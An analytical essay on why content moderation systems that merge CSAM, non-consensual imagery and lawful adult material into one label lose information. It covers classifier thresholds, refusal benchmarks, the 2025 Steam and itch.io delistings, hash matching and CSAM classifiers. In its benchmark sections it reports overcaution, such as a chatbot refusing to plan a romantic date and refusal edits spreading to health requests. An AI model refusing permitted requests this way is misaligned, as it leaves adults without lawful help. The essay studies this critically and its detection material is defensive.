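A merged category, meaning one label for two or more of CSAM, NCII and consensual adult material, loses information at each step from annotation to public reporting. Annotators apply the label's definition to examples, and engineers train a classifier on the results. The classifier scores new items, and the company picks a threshold score above which its system refuses a request, removes a file or alerts a reviewer. Months later, the company may publish a count of these actions.

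Take again the bedroom clip that scored 0.97 for "sexual", and suppose that one of the two people in it is seventeen.

### From definition to score

If the guidelines contain only the label "sexual", one annotator can guess that the person in a clip is seventeen and another can guess twenty, but both will tick "sexual" and the records will show full agreement. With separate labels, the clip would be recorded as disputed, and a supervisor could check it.

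Finer taxonomies tend to produce lower agreement figures, but some of the disagreement is informative. Ghosh and colleagues report about 74% agreement among annotators of the Aegis data. They also offered a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous exchanges, which annotators used 3,461 times, more than any single category of risk. Developers can decide later whether to treat those exchanges as safe or unsafe. However, annotators labelled whole conversations rather than separate prompts and responses, so a request for abusive material that the model refused can end up with the same label as one that it fulfilled.

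Nobody can restore a lost distinction without going through the material again, and with CSAM that means exposing more reviewers to it.

The classifier learns to reproduce the annotators' labels, and it learns most from the common cases. In the Aegis data, "Sexual" outnumbers "Sexual Minor" by about eighteen to one. Suppose NVIDIA had merged the two labels and no exchange carried both. A model that recognised every adult example but missed every example involving a minor would still find about 95% of the merged class, and an engineer who looked only at that figure would not notice the failure.

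The trained classifier then gives the clip its 0.97. If the score is calibrated, 97% of the items that receive it are sexual. The score is the classifier's confidence that the label fits, but people easily misread it as a measure of how bad the item is.

Yin and colleagues tested whether classifier scores track severity, using responses that human annotators had graded for severity across all eleven of their topics. Llama Guard 3 gave unsafe responses an average probability above 0.9 of being "unsafe" at every severity level. For 279 queries, the test set held several responses of differing severity. Llama Guard 3 ranked them in the wrong order for 56 of those queries, and the team's own BingoGuard did so for 80. Llama Guard 2 caught 65.6% of the most extreme responses, compared with 73.4% of those one level below. A company therefore can't rely on a higher threshold to flag only the worst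 material.

### Where to set the threshold

A simple formula gives the best threshold for a calibrated score. Let p be the probability that an item breaks a given rule, C_FP the cost of a false positive (blocking an item the rule allows), and C_FN the cost of a false negative (letting through an item the rule forbids).

Blocking is a mistake only if the item was allowed, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting the item through is a mistake only if it was forbidden, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

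p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

and solving for p gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. The costs in the table are invented, with one wrongful block as the unit.

| What p measures | Cost of a wrongful block | Cost of a miss | Block when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that the item is CSAM | 1 | 999 | 0.001 |
| The chance that it is erotica, for a user of unknown age | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
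| The chance that it is erotica, for a verified adult | 1 | 0 | 1, so never |

One merged score cannot work for all three rows. If the company sets the threshold for "sexual" at 0.001, it blocks everything with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sexual, including swimming lessons, leaflets on breast cancer, sex-education pages and much LGBTQ writing. A threshold of 0.25 suits users of unknown age but blocks lawful erotica for verified adults. The third row is the most dangerous to apply, because a company that wants to stop blocking erotica for verified adults has to switch off the merged filter for them, which also disables its check for CSAM.

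The company also can't work out the chance that a clip is CSAM from a score of 0.97 for "sexual", because that chance depends on how common CSAM is among sexual items on the service.

In another invented example, a service handles 1,000,000 sexual items, of which 1,000 are CSAM and the rest are lawful. A merged classifier that works perfectly flags all 1,000,000, and 0.1% of the flagged items are CSAM. A dedicated CSAM classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 950 of the CSAM items and 9,990 of the lawful ones. Of those 10,940 flagged items, 8.7% are CSAM.

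The costs from the first row of the earlier table show how much this is worth.

| Policy | CSAM items missed | Lawful items blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 1,000 | 0 | 999,000 |
| Block everything with the merged flag | 0 | 999,000 | 999,000 |
| Block what the dedicated classifier flags | 50 | 9,990 | 59,940 |

With these numbers, the merged flag doesn't help decide whether to block or allow material, because blocking everything and allowing everything cost the same. The dedicated classifier cuts the cost by 94%, but its flags still need human review because more than nine in ten are on lawful material.

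The rule assumes a calibrated score, which is hard to achieve for rare material. To check whether items scored at 0.001 really are CSAM one time in a thousand, reviewers would have to look at several thousand of them to expect even a handful of true cases. The Aegis data has only a few dozen examples of "Sexual Minor", far too few for this check. How many wrongful blocks are as bad as one missed item is also a moral judgement that no dataset can settle. Someone who puts the number at 9,999 gets a threshold ten times lower.

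### Refusing, banning and reporting

The threshold depends on the action as well as the label, because a wrongful ban does more damage than a wrongful block. Suppose one wrongful ban is as bad as 100 wrongful blocks, and failing to ban someone who uploaded CSAM is still as bad as 999. The threshold for a ban is then 100 / 1,099, or about 0.091. An item flagged by the dedicated classifier has a 0.087 chance of being CSAM, far above the threshold for blocking but just below the threshold for banning. The threshold for a report to the authorities should be higher still, because a report links a named person to a serious crime.

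OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, lists measures that make sense only for CSAM, including dedicated detection tools, human review of serious signals, permanent bans, and reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects them in the United States. OpenAI warns that its general moderation service does not replace dedicated CSAM detection. For flags from that service, it suggests a wider range of responses, from blocking content to slowing down repeat offenders.

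A company with a single label for sexual content has to respond to all of it in the same way. If it bans and reports everyone the label catches, it punishes people who wrote a love scene and sends investigators 999 irrelevant reports for each useful one. If it only refuses, a person who tries to make CSAM gets the same brief message as a novelist and can try again. Neither response finds and removes other copies of NCII, which is what the victim most needs.

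A system with a single label for sexual content also has no basis for choosing what message to give with a refusal. An ethical reason suits a refusal to sexualise a child, but it insults an adult who asked for lawful erotica in a product that doesn't offer it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified language models' refusals of many kinds of request by the reason given. About 70% appealed to ethics, and 23% gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics 92% of the time, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason equally often. The study did not single out sexual requests.

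However, a company can carefully define three separate categories and still end up with a model that refuses requests from all of them. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) tested a way of editing a model's weights so that it refuses one chosen category of request. On a small version of Google's Gemma 3, editing for sexual requests raised refusals of those requests from 55% to 95%, but it also raised refusals of crime-related requests from 64% to 92% and of health-related requests from 10% to 70%. Editing for crime alone raised refusals of sexual requests to 85%. The health figures are all multiples of ten, which suggests a very small sample, but the spillover appears in every category.

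### What benchmarks and statistics count

If a benchmark scores models by how many of 100 sexual prompts they refuse, and 95 ask for erotica about adults while 5 ask for sexual content about children, a model that refuses the 95 and complies with the 5 scores 95%. A model that does the opposite, which is what an adult fiction service would want, scores 5%. The single score for the category ranks the first model far higher, although no company could defend its behaviour.

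Real benchmarks have more prompts, but they often have a similar flaw. When Yin and colleagues compared guard models on public datasets, they scored only whether a model labeled each text safe or unsafe, because the datasets define their topics differently. A model could call an abusive text "profanity" and still get full credit.

Scoring conventions also affect training. The same team found that training on responses from its mildest risk level, which includes sexual-health education, improved results on its own test but lowered them on other benchmarks, which probably count such responses as safe. The team left these responses out of the final training data for the safe-or-unsafe decision.

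Some researchers measure the opposite error, refusing requests that a model should accept. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests image generators on 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky and 1,785 harmful ones. Generators that were safer on the harmful prompts also refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. Sexual content is one of the nine categories. However, the benchmark treats "not safe for work" images as harmful and expects harmless prompts to suit a general audience. Refusing to generate a lawful nude of an invented adult therefore counts as safe, even though the benchmark was designed to detect excessive caution. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what is harmful, and show how to regenerate the prompts for a different policy.

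*MinorBench* (2025) scores refusals as correct because it assumes the user is a child. It tested six models on 299 prompts in six categories, one of them sexual, under four versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of the prompts under one version and 97.0% under another. The same model can evidently behave very differently for different audiences, so a refusal rate means little unless the benchmark specifies who is asking.

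Few studies have directly measured how chatbots treat lawful sexual content, and their results conflict. In *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, Lai (2025) gave four models 20 role-play requests in April and May 2025, at four levels from romance to graphic sex. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20, including one to plan a romantic date. GPT-4o joined in with romance but steered away from explicit scenes, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went further before refusing the graphic requests. DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent and sometimes promised to stay respectful while continuing the scene in the same reply. One mildly suggestive request scored 0 for Claude and 4 for both Gemini and DeepSeek, on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 4 (sexual activity). The sample was small and companies have since replaced these models, but refusing to plan a date is what one would expect if a single category covered everything from romance to pornography.

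The more recent study, *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026), found that models rarely refuse to discuss books. It put 17 prompts about each of 400 books, half of them restricted, to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models refused 0.07% of the 40,800 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest refusal rate for restricted books, at 10 of 3,400 prompts. The two studies don't contradict each other, because discussing an existing book is much easier to allow than writing a new sex scene. Neither study measures how often current models wrongly refuse adults who ask for lawful erotica.

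Finally, the merged category affects published statistics. Suppose the invented service reports that it acted on 1,000,000 sexual items last year. If CSAM doubles from 1,000 items to 2,000 and nothing else changes, the total rises by 0.1%, and no reader would notice. If the service starts to allow erotica for verified adults, the total may fall by half, and a reader might conclude that it had relaxed its enforcement against CSAM. A company can use its reports to NCMEC to count CSAM cases separately, and could use removal requests under the Take It Down Act to do the same for NCII. But counts of reports and requests don't show how many lawful items the filter removed by mistake.

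### Steam and itch.io, July 2025

Two online game shops faced the same pressure in the same month, but they had very different information about what they sold. Valve approves every product page on its shop, Steam, before the product goes on sale. Itch.io, a marketplace for independent developers, lets anyone publish at any time and had more than two million pages.

The dispute began with *No Mercy*, a game about rape and incest. Dodds reports in *‘Financial companies shouldn’t be in this position’*, for The Independent, that almost 70,000 people signed a petition against it in spring 2025. Its makers withdrew it from Steam, and itch.io banned it. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, said it had found hundreds of similar games. It then turned to the payment companies.

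In an open letter dated 10 or 11 July (reports differ), Collective Shout asked PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and others to stop serving platforms that host "rape, incest and child sexual abuse-themed games". The phrase covers material that the law treats differently. In the United States, a drawn depiction of child sexual abuse may be a crime under section 1466A, while a game about incest between fictional adults is lawful unless a court finds it obscene. Dodds notes that the letter also refers sometimes to games that endorse sexual violence and sometimes to games that feature it.

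Steam changed its rules on 15 July to ban "certain kinds of adult content". It removed fairly few games, most of them explicitly pornographic and about incest. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Steam bends to payment processors on porn games*, Valve said losing payment methods would have stopped customers from buying other games too. Valve offered the affected developers credits towards publishing another title.

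On 23 July, itch.io hid every page marked as adult from search and browsing. The industry newsletter Game File counted more than 20,000 games that users could no longer find. They included *Mouthwashing*, a widely praised horror game about the aftermath of sexual abuse, and *SABBAT*, a 2013 text adventure in which the player can become a monster and destroy capitalism.

itch.io's *Update on NSFW content* (2025) explains the difference from Steam. Creators on itch.io tag their own pages, and the company did not trust those tags enough to pick out particular themes. It was also too small to resist its payment partners for long. Most of the hidden pages still existed, and buyers kept their purchases, though the review led to some permanent removals. By the end of July, itch.io had begun to list free adult games again.

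The company already had separate rules for the worst material. It had never allowed sexualised minors or sexualised images of real people, and it responded to such content with bans, refunds and withheld earnings. But it had no reliable way to sort the rest, so a demand about a few themes affected the whole adult category, including games that nobody had complained about. Steam had less to sort, better records and more bargaining power, so comparing the two does not show how much difference labelling alone made.

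The payment companies and the shops disagreed about who had demanded what. In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and said that it allows all lawful purchases and expects merchants to prevent unlawful ones. Valve replied the same day, in a statement that appears in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). It said that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly and had dealt with the payment processors, the firms that handle card transactions for shops. Valve said it had told the processors that it tries to sell whatever is legal to distribute, but they rejected this, citing Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

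Both accounts can be true. PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?* describes the rule as covering "illegal or brand-damaging transactions". This is also a merged category, and a cautious processor can enforce it against lawful games without instruction from Mastercard.

Collective Shout said it had never meant to target adult content in general or LGBTQ creators, and that itch.io would have avoided the problem if it had moderated properly. Its campaigns manager, Caitlin Roper, told TweakTown that losing access to rape games was "a minor inconvenience". The International Game Developers Association saw much greater harm, saying in a statement quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Game industry fires back as certain adult games continue to be delisted* that the removals had disproportionately hurt developers of legal, consensual content, including creators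 from marginalised groups. The two sides disagree about C_FP, the weight the threshold rule gives to removing a game that should have stayed.

By April 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission had warned PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard against refusing customers for their political or religious views. The letters cite an executive order of August 2025. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC sends debanking letters to PayPal, Stripe, Visa, Mastercard* (2026), the order also protects involvement in lawful industries. PC Gamer reports that a federal bank regulator had named adult entertainment as one of nine sectors facing restricted access to large banks' services. Adult game developers might benefit from the letters, although they were not the intended beneficiaries.

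### When merging makes sense

The case for a merged category is strongest when classifiers are worst at detecting CSAM. The dedicated classifier in the worked example misses 50 items of CSAM, while a company that blocks everything sexual misses none. Whether that justifies blocking the rest depends on s, the share of sexual items on a service that are CSAM. With errors weighted as before, the average penalty per item is 1 − s for blocking everything and 0.05 × 999 × s + 0.01 × (1 − s) for the dedicated classifier, where the first term covers misses and the second covers false alarms. The two penalties are equal when s is about 0.019, so blocking everything is the better policy if more than roughly one sexual item in fifty is CSAM.

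A worse classifier strengthens the argument for blocking. If it catches only half of the CSAM, the break-even point falls to about one item in five hundred. An anonymous image host with a history of abuse might well be above that rate, while a publisher of erotic novels would be far below it. The same reasoning applies to a tool that edits photographs of real people, since the tool can't reliably establish consent. This reasoning supports only blocking, because uncertainty about what a file shows gives a company a reason to withhold it but not to accuse the uploader.

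Small teams have a practical argument for merging the categories. One rule is easier to write, explain and enforce than three, and every borderline category needs trained people to judge it, which itch.io did not have enough of. The argument is weaker for known CSAM images, because small companies can get free or subsidised help. OpenAI's guide lists several options, including a matching service from the Internet Watch Foundation (a British charity) and an open-source review console. None of these would have helped itch.io distinguish *Mouthwashing* from *No Mercy*. Even the smallest American service must report CSAM that it finds, so a service that uses one rule for blocking still needs a separate procedure for reporting.

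Payment and store rules can make the distinction commercially pointless. Stevivor's *itch.io reindexes free NSFW games as Stripe doubles down on moderation* quotes itch.io as saying that Stripe, one of its two main processors, would not support "content designed for sexual gratification" because of restrictions from Stripe's banking partners. A shop that depends on Stripe cannot sell such work however carefully it labels it, and a developer who sells through Steam must likewise follow Steam's rules. But payment rules apply only when a processor handles a sale, so itch.io could list free adult games again within about a week. Rules of this kind also change. Tom's Hardware's *Steam enforces Australian age verification via credit cards* (2026) reports that Australian law has required an over-18 check on online game sales since September 2026, so Steam now has to consider the buyer's age there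 as well as the game's content.

Finally, some products have no use for sexual content. When a bank's customer-service bot refuses to write a love scene, it does almost no harm, so C_FP is close to zero and a very low threshold is sensible. The same is true of a homework assistant for ten-year-olds, where the refusals that *MinorBench* scores as correct are appropriate. A very low threshold is a poor fit for a health service, because its users have good reasons to ask about sex.

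Even then, the company can record CSAM, NCII and adult material separately, refuse all three, and add the counts together whenever it wants a total. If it records only a merged count, it can't split that count later. With a single label, if the bank's bot receives an image of child sexual abuse, its staff have to pick it out from the flirtatious messages and obscene jokes that carry the same flag.

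## How systems detect minors and missing consent

To record CSAM, NCII and adult material separately, a company needs separate evidence for each label, and the file contains only some of it. A clip filmed in a bedroom can be plainly explicit without showing whether the people in it consented. Estimating age from appearance is enough to identify a six-year-old as a minor, but it is nearly useless for a seventeen-year-old.

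The rest of the evidence has to come from people. Analysts at child-protection organisations examine an image and confirm that it shows a child. Victims tell platforms that they did not consent. For commercial pornography, American law requires producers to check and keep performers' identity documents, and since October 2021 Mastercard has expected sites that sell adult content to document the age and consent of everyone shown. The couple who film themselves can therefore create such evidence in advance, but a former partner who leaks the film will not have it.

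### Matching known images

The most dependable check for CSAM looks for copies of images that someone has already examined. A program reduces each image to a short string of numbers called a hash. An ordinary file hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, but a perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the image. Meta's PDQ, which OpenAI's developer guide recommends among other tools, produces a 256-bit perceptual hash.

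The system then compares the hash of an upload with a list of hashes of known CSAM. The hashes rarely match exactly, so the system measures the distance between them. *CSAM Detection*, documentation from the moderation software company Hive, describes a service that returns every matching entry with its distance from the upload. The operator sets the maximum distance. A higher maximum catches more altered copies, but also more innocent pictures that resemble something on the list.

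A company needs a hash list as well as matching software. NCMEC offers lists for known CSAM, other exploitative material and AI-generated CSAM. A platform could not lawfully store the images for this purpose, but it can check uploads against the lists without them.

A match is strong evidence because an analyst has already assessed age and context, and that assessment holds for every later copy, so the software doesn't have to estimate anyone's age. But it can't recognise a new photograph or a newly generated image. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools, points to a growing supply of such material from sextortion (blackmail with intimate images) and generative AI.

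Hash matching is of limited use on an image generator's output, because nearly all of it is new, but it is more useful on inputs. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some ChatGPT users uploaded CSAM and asked the model to describe it in detail. A filter that read only the typed request might miss this. OpenAI checks uploads against hashes from its own child-safety team and from a library that Thorn maintains. It also removes CSAM from training data.

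### Classifiers for new material

For images that aren't on any list, a company has to rely on a classifier's estimate. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build such a classifier.

A developer can train a model on confirmed CSAM. Possessing this material is a crime in most places, so the developer needs the cooperation of an organisation that is legally allowed to handle it. The alternative is to combine two ordinary models, one that detects nudity and one that estimates age, and to flag images in which a naked person looks young. This method requires no abuse material, but it misses images in which the child's face is out of view or the abuse involves no obvious nudity. It also wrongly flags innocent images, such as a photo of a toddler in the bath.

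According to François and colleagues, fewer than five classifiers for new CSAM were on sale in April 2026, and two of them, Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API, accounted for most of the use that platforms disclosed. None of the vendors had published standard documentation of errors. A safety team cannot sensibly choose a threshold without knowing how often a tool misses AI-generated images or how well it works on darker skin.

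On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released its own image classifier and announced it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Until then it had no such tool to offer developers, and its guide sent them to Thorn and Google. The classifier is free to organisations that apply and pass vetting. It returns a risk score, so reviewers can look at the most likely cases first, and a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated, which helps investigators decide whether there is a child to find.

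Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also reported that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second result follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises the share of correct flags by a factor of 1.9. The improvement is that reviewers have fewer images to check, and neither figure measures how much abuse both tools miss.

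Early partners provided some evidence from outside the company. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation firm, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases in which drawings or animations sexualised children. These percentages can't be used to rank the partners' services, because the partners tested different material and counted different outcomes. A person should review each flag, since more than a quarter of the high-confidence flags at fal were not confirmed as new CSAM.

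OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, how well it performs and where it fails. ROOST calls it the first for any CSAM classifier. According to the card, the developers have not tested the classifier on video, and it performs worse on images of the youngest children. Doubt about whether the person is a minor is unlikely to explain the weaker performance on those images, since infants are easy to tell from adults.

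The largest gap in the card is between racial groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble what circulates online, a platform that relied on this classifier would protect Black children much less than other children.

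It is impossible to judge whether competing classifiers do better, because their makers publish no comparable figures. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar gaps elsewhere, since researchers have found racial disparities in text moderation and image filtering for years. They add that American racial categories poorly describe what a camera records, so a better test would also need better labels.

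The praise deserves some caution because Camille François, a co-author of both articles on model cards, is the founding president of ROOST, which integrated the classifier into its own review software at launch. OpenAI is a founding member of ROOST, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). The disparity is still more credible than the favourable figures, because it reflects badly on the product of the company that published it. An outside test would be better still. François and her co-authors propose that NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation keep a secure test set and run developers' models on it, so that nobody else has to hold the images.

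### Reviewers, reports and a father's photographs

After a match or a high score, a trained reviewer looks at the file. If it is CSAM, the company reports it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, and NCMEC passes the report to the police force that seems to have jurisdiction. OpenAI advises developers to include details such as IP addresses and device identifiers, because police may be unable to trace anyone without them. The legal duty to report does not oblige a company to look for CSAM.

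Human review can also affect whether police need a warrant to open a reported file. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that an officer needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google had reported based on hash matches, because no Google employee had looked at those particular files. Other appeals courts have ruled differently on similar searches.

The number of reports is a poor measure of the amount of abuse. ROOST notes that a few companies send the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered services send few or none. A free classifier could raise the total without any increase in abuse, because more services would start looking for it.

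Reviewers can see more than a classifier does, but often not enough to judge an image correctly. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before an emergency video appointment, so he took some with his phone, which copied them to his Google account. A doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered. Two days after taking the pictures, the father found that Google had disabled his account. He lost his email, contacts and years of family photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider.

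Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times in August 2022, calling the father Mark. Police had searched everything in his account under a warrant, and the investigator concluded that Mark had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account. Hill also found a father in Houston who had lost his account after photographing his son for a doctor.

Even the ban on child sexual exploitation material, which has the widest support, cannot be applied from the image alone. No hash list could have contained Mark's photographs, because he had just taken them. The classifier correctly detected a naked child, but the photographs were lawful because they were not sexual. The best evidence of that was the nurse's request, which was not in the pictures. Context can also make an innocent image unacceptable. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues mention a family photograph that becomes exploitation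 material when a stranger posts it on a pornographic site.

Google's initial flag is easier to defend than its later handling of the case. A classifier sensitive enough to catch new abuse images will sometimes flag a medical photograph, and a reviewer who sees only the photograph may agree with the flag. But Google did not change its decision even after the police had examined the context and cleared the father. An appeal process that considered outside evidence would have corrected the mistake without making the classifier less sensitive.

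In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it banned and reported any user who tried to generate or upload CSAM. It has since adopted a more gradual response to some violations. According to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, under the November 2026 measures ChatGPT answers flagged attempts to obtain such material with a warning about the harm, removes the conversation, pauses the account for 24 hours and directs the user to specialist help. Repeated violations can lead to closure of the account and a report to the authorities. A graded response makes sense for typed requests, which are weaker evidence than a file and may come from someone who can still be persuaded to stop. The company is still legally required to report any CSAM it finds.

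The same announcement touches on children who report abuse, a case for which Egal and Taskin found no category in safety taxonomies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commissioned guidance for developers on how AI systems should respond to these reports, and the Tech Coalition, an industry group, has published it.

### Complaints as evidence of missing consent

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) usually has no equivalent of the NCMEC analyst, so the person shown has to say that they did not consent. The Take It Down Act's removal duty depends on such a statement, as did the reporting forms platforms offered before the Act.

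People normally complain after an intimate picture has been published, when others may already have saved it. StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL launched with Meta in December 2021, lets adults act earlier. A woman who fears that a former partner will post a picture selects her copy of it on the StopNCII website. Her device computes a hash of the picture and sends only the hash. Participating companies compare uploads with a shared list of hashes and decide under their own rules what to do about a match.

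Companies use the same technique against CSAM, but a hash on NCMEC's list represents an analyst's finding, which is true of every copy of the image, while a hash on StopNCII's list represents one person's objection. The same picture might be lawful on a site where that person chose to publish it, and they may withdraw the hash later. StopNCII also cannot confirm that the person who submits a picture is the person in it, so platforms have good reason to check a match before they act on it.

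The service works only with companies that take part, and the victim needs a copy of the picture. It is especially weak against deepfakes, because anyone can generate another image of the same person, with a new hash, in seconds. People under 18 have separate services, NCMEC's Take It Down in the United States and Report Remove in Britain. Take It Down is older than the Act of the same name.

Systems that search for a person's likeness don't need a copy of the offending material. YouTube began offering this kind of search to its paid creators in October 2025. A creator supplies an identity document and a video of her face, and the system looks for videos in which her face may have been altered or generated. She reviews the results and can ask for removal. But a face match shows only who appears in a video, so she still has to say what she objects to. She also has to hand over biometric data,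 and the service doesn't help people who have never enrolled, such as a schoolgirl or an office worker.

The operator of an image generator has better evidence in the request itself, and can refuse to undress a colleague in an uploaded photograph. Adults who would consent to such an edit of their own picture would lose a lawful use unless the service could verify them. That loss is small compared with the harm that follows when a service grants such requests to anyone, as X's chatbot Grok did around the start of 2026.

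### What platforms do with a complaint

A complaint helps only if the platform acts on it. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei and colleagues tested whether X does. They posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people, then reported 25 through X's form for non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringements.

X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours. It removed none of the others in more than three weeks.

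The law behind each form probably explains the difference. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection from lawsuits over what its users post. In 2024 X faced no comparable federal penalty for ignoring a report of non-consensual nudity. X also permitted consensual adult content, so its reviewers had to decide whether to believe such a report, while a copyright notice came with a sworn statement and an established procedure.

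Copyright is a bad substitute for a rule about consent. It normally belongs to whoever took the picture, so a woman can claim it in a selfie but not in a video her partner shot. A takedown notice also requires a name and contact details, which the platform may pass on to the person who posted the image.

The audit was small and covered one platform at one time, but 25 out of 25 against none is too large a difference to put down to chance. It predates the Take It Down Act, and there seems to be no comparable measurement yet from after May 2026, when the 48-hour duty began. The audit would be hard to repeat because nobody can make a valid request under the Act on behalf of an invented person. Researchers would need volunteers willing to have synthetic nudes of themselves posted in public.

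Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study of deepfake forums predates the removal duty and covers sites that did not appear to be removing anything. The table shows the average weekly difference between actual and estimated activity on each site. The researchers withheld the names of two sites.

| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly difference | Rank among the sections tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
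| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The last column reports a placebo test. The researchers repeated the analysis for ordinary sections, as if the new law had targeted each of them, and ranked all the sections by how far they departed from their estimates after the event relative to before it. A deepfake section that ranks first changed more by this measure than any ordinary section. Only ten sections were available on 4chan, so even first place gives a p-value of 0.1, which is not normally considered significant.

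The timing and the tagging data also weaken any claim that the law drove activity up. Activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote and around the time of a British deadline under the Online Safety Act. 4chan was offline for eleven days in April. The fall in posts tagged "celebrities" on Website B might mean that users had stopped using an incriminating tag.

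Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro took a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board and found that 86.1% asked for synthetic NCII. They collected only titles and text, not images. Users often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. A forum could easily find these requests from their wording, but the researchers found no sign of removals on any of the three sites.

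Pressure on a forum like MrDeepfakes has to come from outside. The site said it closed because a critical service provider had cut it off. But it had opened in 2018, about a week after Reddit banned its own deepfake community. Blocking an image at the generator has the advantage that there is no picture to post elsewhere.

### Children and adult sexual content in training data

Image generators provide a technical argument against treating the categories separately. A policy can ban CSAM and allow adult nudity, but a model trained on lawful material that includes both innocent pictures of children and adult pornography may be able to combine the two into CSAM, even if it was never trained on a picture of abuse.

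*Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that works on responsible technology, recommends that developers remove CSAM from training data and keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content. Developers can separate the two by excluding the adult content, excluding the depictions of children, or training different models on each. OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and several other companies have publicly committed to the paper's principles.

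The worry rests on a well-established ability of image models to combine features that rarely or never appeared together in their training data. OpenAI demonstrated an early image model in 2021 with pictures of armchairs shaped like avocados, which were probably rare in its training data. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied this ability under controlled conditions in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023). They trained small image models on simple shapes that varied in colour and size, leaving out some combinations. The models learned to produce the missing combinations once they had learned the separate features.

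Direct evidence about abuse imagery is much harder to get. OpenAI notes that testing models with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, is illegal in the United States, so a developer cannot lawfully train two models and compare what they produce. Cases of misuse don't isolate the cause either. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in 2023 that LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images, included links to more than a thousand images that outside organisations confirmed as CSAM. Developers had used parts of that collection to train popular open models, so those models may have learned from real abuse as well as by combining concepts. The recommendation rests on inference from harmless cases and on how severe the harm would be if the inference is right. That is a reasonable basis for a precaution, but nobody has published a measurement of how much risk the precaution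 removes.

Some companies go further than separation requires. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from the video-model developer Runway, states that the company uses hash matching, classifiers and language models to keep sexual content out of its training data, whether it involves minors or adults. This is the simplest approach for a company that does not plan to offer adult material. A company that does would instead have to exclude children from the training data. The resulting model would have to be a separate product, because it could not illustrate a picture book or a family picnic.

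A dedicated adult model also depends on evidence of age, which is unreliable near eighteen. If a collection of a billion images included 50 million that showed minors, a filter that found 99% of them would miss 500,000. Many of those would probably show older teenagers, whom the filter is most likely to mistake for adults. The developer would still need to filter requests and finished images. Those filters protect only a service that the developer runs itself, so the choice of training data matters more when a company releases a model for others to run on their own computers.

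The objection is a good reason for an image company not to offer sexual content from a general-purpose model, but it doesn't justify using a single label for uploads. A developer who wants to keep images of children separate from pornography must first be able to identify each. A company that follows the recommendation therefore needs separate labels before training starts, earlier than other companies do.

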